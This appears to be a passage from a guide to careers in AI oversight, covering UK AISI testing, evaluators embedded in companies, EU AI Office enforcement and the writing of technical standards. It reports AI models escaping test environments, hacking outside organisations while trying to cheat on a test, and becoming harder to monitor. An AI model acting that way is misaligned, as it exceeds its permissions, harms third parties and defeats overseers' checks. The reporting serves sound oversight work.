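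Zero Energy probably can't measure much further improvement in models, at least in its present form, because once a model succeeds every time, a stronger one can only do it faster or more cheaply. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The test took five months to build, and models beat it on its first use, so much of the job is now replacing tests.

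### Staff and software at AISI

AISI divides this work among several kinds of specialist. A research scientist turns a threat model into an experiment, chooses the statistics and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. An engineer builds the simulated network, runs many copies of the model at once and keeps them off the real internet. Domain specialists know the subject of the test. They might be former penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems, or virologists who can tell a workable laboratory procedure from a plausible mistake.

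A workstream lead runs a whole area, such as cyber. The lead decides which questions deserve months of work, agrees terms with AI companies and is responsible for what goes to ministers. The job requires good judgement about wording, because officials may remember a result such as "solved every run" and forget its caveats.

The work in these posts overlaps a good deal, and mistakes often happen in the gaps between specialities. For example, a research scientist could analyse twelve runs perfectly and never think to check a router. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

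Testers at AISI run many of their evaluations in Inspect, free open-source software that the institute developed. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that contains the model's instructions and tools, and a scorer that checks the results. Because the parts are separate, an engineer can improve the elicitation without changing the tasks, or give the same tasks to a different model. The software can also repeat each task and keep a log for the people who read transcripts.

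Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it. Anyone can download it, so a newcomer can write a small evaluation and show the result to an employer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A government tester typically sees a finished model for a short time. AISI had four days with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. Some private evaluators now get longer and broader access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more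 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

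An evaluator inside a company could examine things that a short test can't cover, such as how staff use an unreleased model or whether the company's own tests were thorough. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's position, because METR is there by invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal authority. The company chooses the evaluator and can presumably decline to renew the agreement. Companies don't choose their government testers, but those testers also need permission to see the model.

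### AISI's dependence on goodwill

AISI tests models only with their developers' consent, and changing that would take legislation. The weakness of this position became obvious in early September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without letting AISI test it first. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that it was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed.

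On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a real concern, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive to send abroad, even to an ally.

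The White House withdrew the request 17 days after that report, according to a Telegraph account repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That count runs from one newspaper report to another, so the actual interruption may have been longer, and the gap over Mythos 5.1 had begun before the first report. A month later, AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

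Testing a model before release is meant to show ministers what it can do before customers have it. Even a short interruption or late delivery of the model can defeat that purpose. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took nearly two days, and testers may need several rounds to fix mistakes and improve the elicitation.

An institute that depends on companies for access could also be tempted to go easy on them. AISI's incident report on Mythos 5 and its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks are some evidence that it has resisted this temptation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on privileged access by also doing other work, such as helping to set requirements for British firms that test AI. That would make AISI useful even when a company refuses to cooperate, but finding out what the newest models can do requires access to them.

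### CAISSI and the White House

AISI's American counterpart, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Running models may not be the main expense, since twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy come to about $2,000 at the median cost. Specialists' time is much more expensive. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, CAISSI's whole budget would employ 40 people and leave nothing for equipment.

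The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the centre.

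In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, had earlier reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office also asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

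Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, which the administration has largely trusted to police itself. The arrangement is informal, which adds to the worry because outsiders can't easily see who approved or blocked a report. Others think the division has little influence to lose because it is tiny and has no permanent leader, and that working near the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. A White House that wants to review every new model before its allies do also needs someone who can test them.

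The timing fits either reading. Congress was asking about the missing reports before news of the new arrangement appeared, so the arrangement doesn't by itself explain why they are missing. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, so White House influence may have begun before the reports stopped. A larger budget would support the optimistic view, but a published report that is unwelcome to a major American developer would be better evidence. A candidate for a job at CAISSI could reasonably ask who would have to approve such a report.

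## Enforcing an AI law from inside the regulator

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand the access that AISI and CAISI have to negotiate. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

The office's powers grow in severity, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and information. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific advisers raise a formal alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a company to fix a problem or take a model off the market. The Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of turnover, which would exceed €9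 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It can also fine a company for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, even if the company has broken no other rule.

### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". By 1 September it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which requires them to test their models, reduce risks and protect the models from theft.

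According to Nemko Digital, a firm that advises on AI compliance, the office's questions included how companies protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems, and how they secure their buildings. The office also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

A technical officer has to turn each topic into questions whose answers someone can check. On security, the officer should ask how many people can copy the model's full weights, when an outside team last tried to steal them, and how far that team got. A company asked only whether its weights are secure is likely to say yes. On outside evaluators, the officer might ask how many days they had, which version they tested, and whether its safeguards were on. Every company should get the same questions and answer in the same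 units, so that the officer can compare the replies.

Many developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how to show compliance with the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other developers for more information in greater detail. Meta was the best-known developer that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May.

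### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

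Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more detail on four subjects, listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The first column of the table shows these subjects, and the other columns give examples of weak and strong answers.

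| What the Commission wants to know | An answer that proves little | Evidence an officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents happened | "We know of three" | The total number of test runs, how many the company reviewed and how it chose them |
| Where they affected the EU | "No European customer suffered harm" | Every outside address the agents contacted, with times, to compare with the victims' own logs |
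| How the company has changed its practices | A new security policy | The results of an attempt to repeat the escape in the repaired environment |
| Whether new models are harder to monitor | "Our monitoring remains effective" | How often monitors caught deliberately planted misbehaviour, for the old model and the new one |

The officer has to ask how the company counted incidents, because the same count can imply different totals. Suppose a company reviewed a random 2% of its test runs and found three intrusions. The best estimate for all the runs is then 150, and anything from about 30 to 440 is plausible. If the company had reviewed every run, the total would be three. If it only looked into complaints from victims, nobody can calculate a total, because some victims may not have noticed.

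Officers can get information from sources besides the company. The Commission can interview company staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Since August, employees have been able to report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel.

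Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the intrusions could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A technical officer can't settle the dispute but can supply facts that affect it, starting with which version of each model escaped and whether customers could already use it. Stan describes one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, so the release dates may matter a good deal.

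Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already called this an investigation in October, but under the law the Commission had not yet opened proceedings against either company.

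### Reading a safety report

Companies publish reports on the tests they run before releasing a model, and they must give the AI Office further documents. Some of the numbers in these reports and documents depend on choices that are easy to mistake for technical necessities. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of ability, OpenAI had to choose how to score the refusal. It counted refusals as successes because it would rather overstate the model's ability than miss it.

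Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the tester leaves them out. An officer comparing one company's 70% with another's 40% could be looking at two models with identical results. The officer should ask for the raw counts, which would show this.

The same report acknowledges that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone can't settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation. That seems right, but an officer can still check part of OpenAI's case. If the evidence of good alignment came largely from reading the model's reasoning, that evidence became weaker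 too, and the officer can ask what other evidence OpenAI has.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Each company would have to say what it chose and why. The Code of Practice requires reasons for some choices but gives companies much freedom in how fully they explain them. The list would make companies easier to compare, and the office could start it from public documents. Officers would still have to judge which choices are acceptable, and a company can write a persuasive justification for a bad one.

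In an open letter to the European Council, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raise the more basic problem that the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about such things as compute use and test results. In the meantime, an officer can at least consider whether anyone outside the company could discover that a given statement was false. A test score reported alone fails this check, but one that comes with the model version, tasks, settings and transcripts passes, because the office can repeat part of the test.

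### Testing a model without the company's consent

If the documents leave too much doubt, the office can run its own tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the office can demand, including source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

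The regulator can ask only for access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and its formal decision has to specify the technical means and a deadline, so the officer needs to design the test first. The officer can check whether a model refuses questions about weapons with much the same access as a customer has. Finding out what the model could do without those refusals requires a version with the safeguards off, or the weights.

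The decision can also set minimum speeds, because a company could obey an order for access and still defeat its purpose by supplying a slow connection. Suppose a test needs 12 runs, one after another, and the model writes 7 million tokens in each. At 100 tokens a second, a run takes about 19 hours and the whole test about 10 days. At 10 tokens a second, the test takes more than three months. A company could also learn the test questions from its own records, so the Commission may require it to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work.

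An officer whose test result differs from the company's should expect an argument about method. Suppose a company reports that attempts to get around its safeguards succeed 2% of the time, and the office succeeds in 25 of 500 attempts, or 5%. The margin of error on the office's figure is about 2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the company can reply that the office used stronger attacks. A careful officer would first repeat the company's test to see whether the 2% holds, and then change one part of the test at a time.

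The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and may keep a standing list of people who answer an open call. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in the past 12 months. This could complicate appointing the evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models, since several of them work under agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude them, but the company under evaluation can object to an appointment. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies as another way to gain experience.

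### From a finding to a remedy

Before ordering a remedy, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. A technical officer's main contribution here is to write commitments specific enough that someone can later tell whether the company has broken them. For example, a commitment could require that no environment for hacking tests has a route to the internet, and that an outside team tries to break out every three months and sends the office its results. "Improve the security of test environments" would be too vague to check. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

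Stronger measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. These work well when customers reach the model through the company's servers. If the company has released the weights for download, it can stop offering them but can't retrieve copies already downloaded. The officer should therefore tell decision-makers how much risk a withdrawal would remove.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law. An officer might have days to decide whether a result is strong enough to justify this.

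A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the company preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company also gets access to the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most documents without redactions if they accept strict confidentiality rules, but the Commission's internal papers remain closed. The officer should therefore assume that the company's experts will check every number. At this stage, good records of model versions, settings and failed runs may be more useful than a cleverer test.

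### How many people enforce the rules

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary because they cover different groups. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, over 40 of them were in its AI safety unit. Stan reported on 28 July 2026 that the evaluation unit had 36. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that about 35 people worked on enforcement. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* notes. These smaller figures probably describe much the same group. Most of the other hundred or so staff do other work, such as promoting AI research and the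 use of AI in Europe.

McNeil reported on 31 July that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to add 53 people, partly to run a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. The two figures may overlap.

In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Pour Demain had already recommended at least that many to supervise general-purpose models. These figures are easy to confuse with the roughly 160 staff that the entire office hoped to have by the end of 2025.

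The office has 36 staff and more than 30 companies to question, or about one person per company. That may be enough to read the replies. If each of 30 replies ran to 400 pages and an officer read 20 pages an hour, the reading would take 600 hours, or about 17 per person. Testing takes far longer, since AISI's hardest simulated network alone took five months to build. Touzet therefore wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. AI Founders expects the office to act mainly on complaints, which would focus its attention on the problems outsiders happen to notice.

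### Why hiring has been slow

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to recruitment in 2025. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Many of the Europeans with the right skills had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The EU's rigid pay scales made it hard to compete with AI companies.

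AISI had about 250 employees by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. It also had more money and more freedom over pay, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference the citizenship rule makes. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the office's safety unit from AISI, and Simon Möller joined it from Google. The Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds in 2024.

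The office has since filled its longest vacancy, the post of lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, and by August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His appointment meets an objection from Petropoulos and Reddel, who warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* against filling the post from within the EU institutions, where they thought suitable scientists were very unlikely to be found.

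The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of AI providers. Up to a fifth of the panel could come from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, so it gives the office access to people it couldn't employ. Members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor new models, according to the European Commission. Most members work in academia, though, and can't replace full-time officers.

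Virkkunen defended the office's capacity by saying that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports them. Cybersecurity skills suit the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiry well but are less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Her answer also didn't address whether 40 people are enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, and in autumn 2026 he still thought enforcement fell short of what he wanted.

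### National and state regulators

The AI Office supervises a minority of the products that people build with AI: those whose provider also made the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for most others, including the ban on certain manipulative systems and the duty to label artificial images and video.

Some of this work is technical but needs no access to a frontier model. To check the labelling rule, an officer could generate 200 images with a product, compress and crop them as social media users do, and count how many still carry a machine-readable mark. National authorities can ask the Scientific Panel for help with harder cases, so a small authority may mainly need someone who can ask it good questions.

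Hiring is likely to be uneven. The Commission said in August that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources. Governments also have a reason to wait, because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The new date is December 2027 for systems such as software that screens job applicants, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

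Two US states have passed laws on frontier models that give existing agencies new duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it lets the attorney general seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, provides for an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, so technical staff under either would probably read safety frameworks and quickly decide which incident reports are serious. Applicants may have to search for vacancies under the names of the parent agencies, neither of which is an obvious place to look for AI work.

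## Writing technical standards for AI

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards for them were late, according to the European Parliament. The AI Act requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and a standard should set out how a company can show that its system does. Companies may ignore the standards and interpret the law for themselves. But the law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard complies, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The people who write standards therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

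### From request to publication

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the European procedure into six steps. The table applies them to EN 18286, the quality-management standard that became the AI Act's first harmonised standard. The table's dates come from Pouget and colleagues, Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert.

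| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission names the legal duties to cover and sets a deadline | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts from national standards bodies agree on a text | Until autumn 2025 |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft and send comments | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the revised text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
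| Publication | CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee | Summer 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect | 14 October 2026 |

The experts drafting a standard aim for unanimity but accept consensus. Countries often send contradictory comments during the enquiry, so the experts have to find a compromise or reject some of the comments. A country whose comments they reject may vote against the standard. The experts can also drop a disputed passage, but then the standard may pass and cover less than the Commission asked for.

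Answering comments takes a lot of time. In late 2025 the risk-management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take about 67 hours of meetings.

### SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST

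SC 42 is the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. By July 2026, it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, had published 18 and was working on 35.

JTC 21 adopts international standards where it can and writes its own where they don't fit EU law. SC 42 already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but its goals and definitions differ from the AI Act's, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, in which "quality" means compliance with the whole Act.

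Staff at NIST, the American agency, write much of its guidance themselves and ask the public for comments. Companies are generally free to ignore this guidance. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in 2026, supports industry-led standards and open protocols for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. It also covers research on how to secure agents and establish their identity. Specialists on NIST's staff earn a salary, while the committees of national delegations don't pay their experts.

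### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

Suppose two auditors have to decide whether software that screens job applications is accurate enough. The miss rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejects, would be a better metric than overall accuracy. If the standard required only that "The system shall be at least 90% accurate," and 100 of 1,000 applicants were suitable, software that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate and would pass.

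The auditors also need comparable test data, because one might choose easier applications than the other. Somebody has to decide which applicants were suitable, too. Using past hiring decisions is convenient, but software that had learned to copy a biased manager would then score well.

The drafter next sets the tolerance. Suppose the limit is a 10% miss rate and two auditors each test 100 suitable applicants. One finds 8 misses and passes the software, while the other finds 12 and fails it, although chance could easily explain the difference. The drafter can instead require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result, to stay below the limit. The standard must then also specify the formula. For 5 misses in 100, the simple formula puts the upper end at 9.3% and the stricter "exact" method puts it at 11.3%, so the auditors could still disagree.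 For 80 misses in 1,000, both methods put it below 10%, so they would agree.

The clause might now read:

> The provider shall measure the miss rate on at least 1,000 suitable applicants from the past 12 months whose applications were not used in training. Two recruiters shall judge each application independently, without seeing the system's decision, and a third shall settle disagreements. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate shall not exceed the limit that the provider has declared and justified in its technical documentation. The provider should repeat the test after retraining the system.

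The verbs in the clause have fixed meanings. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company could therefore ignore the clause's last sentence, which uses "should", and still conform. A drafter who wants to require repeat testing has to persuade the committee to accept "shall" there.

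| Choice | What the clause settles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Auditors count suitable applicants whom the software rejects | Unsuitable applicants it accepts, and whether misses fall mainly on one group |
| Test data | Recent applications that recruiters have judged independently | Prejudices the recruiters share, and people who never applied |
| Tolerance | Sample size and formula | How high the limit should be |
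| Documentation | The provider writes down its limit and reasons | Whether the reasons are good |

Meeting the clause would also take a lot of work. If one applicant in ten is suitable, the provider needs about 10,000 applications to find 1,000 suitable people. At three minutes per application, the two recruiters would spend 500 hours each. A large company could spare the time, but a small one would probably ask the committee for a smaller sample, which would make the test less precise.

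Robustness needs a separate clause because many AI systems give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring measured properties to stay stable under controlled changes, rather than requiring identical outputs. For the hiring software, an auditor could run each application five times, then change the file format or swap some words for synonyms, and count how many decisions change. If the standard lists the changes to test, two auditors can check in the same way that no more than 2% of decisions change. But the list will miss tricks the drafters didn't think of, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the software in white text.

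### How late the standards are

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both dates. EN 18286, which covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, gained legal effect almost 18 months after the first deadline. In October 2026 the standards for the other nine areas were still in development, according to the European Parliament.

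Some drafts had reached a late stage. BSI, the British standards body, issued the risk-management draft for comment on 7 May (*BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European logging standard had also reached its enquiry by June. The draft on accuracy and robustness was due to start its enquiry in February, but Luxembourg's July list of JTC 21's main projects has no draft under that title.

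The original timetable was optimistic. The final text of the AI Act came out in July 2024, only nine months before the first deadline. According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused the delays. Some drafts also needed major revision, and experts rewrote the cybersecurity draft because the Commission found so many problems in it. Pouget and colleagues note that earlier standards for medical devices and radio equipment were late too.

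In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a draft that passes its enquiry. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Skipping the vote could save months, but JTC 21 might publish a standard with errors that reviewers had already pointed out. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway.

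Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk rules should start only when standards and other support were ready. The EU settled on fixed dates instead, delaying the rules for systems such as hiring software by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment made few real changes and mainly gave the EU more time.

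That time may be short. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk-management standard would gain legal effect in April 2027, leaving companies about seven months to adapt. Pouget and colleagues thought companies should ideally have a year. A draft that starts its enquiry after mid-December 2026 would miss the December 2027 date unless JTC 21 uses the shortcut.

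### The Code of Practice as a substitute

None of these standards covers general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any that would. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical tool similar to a standard, but following the Code doesn't give a developer the presumption of compliance.

The Code is laid out like a standard, with numbered commitments divided into measures. Commitment 8, for example, concerns who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy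 risk culture.

Auditors could more easily agree on whether a company has assigned the four responsibilities than on whether its culture is healthy. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted entirely to interpreting this one commitment. It uses legal analysis and practices from other safety-critical industries, and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Writing such a checklist is much like drafting a standard, but it doesn't require consensus among national delegations.

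### Joining a committee

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, which usually charges a fee. In Britain, the BSI committee ART/1 follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. Its counterpart in Luxembourg has 28 delegates. National committees decide which comments to submit and how to vote, and can appoint members to the European groups that write the drafts. A newcomer can start without joining, because anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during its enquiry. A comment that proposes replacement wording is probably more useful to the drafters than a general complaint.

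Writing a standard takes years. JTC 21 met nearly three times a year between its first meeting in June 2021 and its 13th plenary in November 2025. An expert who attended three four-day plenaries a year and spent four hours a week on drafts and calls would work about 290 hours a year, or nearly 1,000 hours over the 41 months that EN 18286 took from request to citation.

CEN and CENELEC don't pay for any of this, so employers mostly do. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts across all digital standards, according to the Commission's FAQ. That is roughly €8,000 each, enough to help with travel but not to replace a salary. StandICT's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards. The EU also funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers and small companies, and gives CEN and CENELEC grants that can pay for outside experts.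 Nonprofits employ a few specialists. Koen Holtman, who helped update *Standard Setting*, works at the AI Standards Lab, and SaferAI's representatives attend as members of national delegations.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people in European AI standard-setting, argues that large technology companies dominate the process and that independent experts are outnumbered and underfunded. The European Commission (2025) replied that far more fundamental-rights groups and experts take part in this work than in standards for other product-safety laws. Both statements could be true. ETUC said in a presentation at a CEN-CENELEC event (2026) that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. ETUC can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but only the national bodies vote, and it doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 member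 countries.

Outsiders can't easily check the balance, because JTC 21's membership and minutes aren't public. The European Commission told campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

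Committee work prepares people well for auditing. An auditor has to judge whether a company's evidence satisfies a clause, and someone who helped write the clause knows which readings the committee rejected. SC 42 has also published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the firms that certify AI management systems. Regulators also need this knowledge of how clauses were drafted. The Commission hires consultants to check draft standards for many EU laws, but it uses its own staff for the AI Act. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Five of the seven officials registered as observers at JTC 21 work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

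### Values and speed

Critics argue that a technical committee should not settle questions of value. The AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues ask who it must be acceptable to. Food scientists can set a limit for lead because they have long experience with similar products. AI systems are too varied for such limits, so Pouget and colleagues expect standards to prescribe procedures that still rely on expert judgement.

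Bisconti and Galisai accept that a general standard can't set the same error limit for chatbots and medical software. They propose that it define the tests and the evidence, and that separate standards for each sector set the limits. This answers part of the objection. In the hiring example, a provider could declare a limit of 40% and still conform if an auditor accepted its reasons. A sector standard could lower the limit to 10%, but its drafters, many of them company employees, would then be deciding how many suitable people may lose a chance at a job. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, says standards must stay technical and leave workers' rights alone. The system would be easier to defend if legislators or regulators set such limits and the committee decided how to measure them.

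AI can also change faster than committees write standards. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that AI models can complete would double eight or nine times in the 41 months that EN 18286 took. Hiring software probably changes more slowly. A duty to keep records or investigate failures can remain useful for years, but a list of known attacks can't. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring companies to refresh their attack tests periodically. Drafters could also keep the list in a separate document that the committee can revise without reopening the standard.

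## Measuring AI trends for policymakers

Anyone who writes a number into an AI rule has to guess how long it will stay useful. Trends researchers try to improve that guess by estimating how much compute developers use, what a given ability costs and how fast both are changing, usually from incomplete public evidence. Two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR, produce much of the best-known work. Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps free public data on more than 3,200 AI models, as well as on chips and data centres. METR tracks how fast AI abilities are growing and also has evaluators inside Anthropic.

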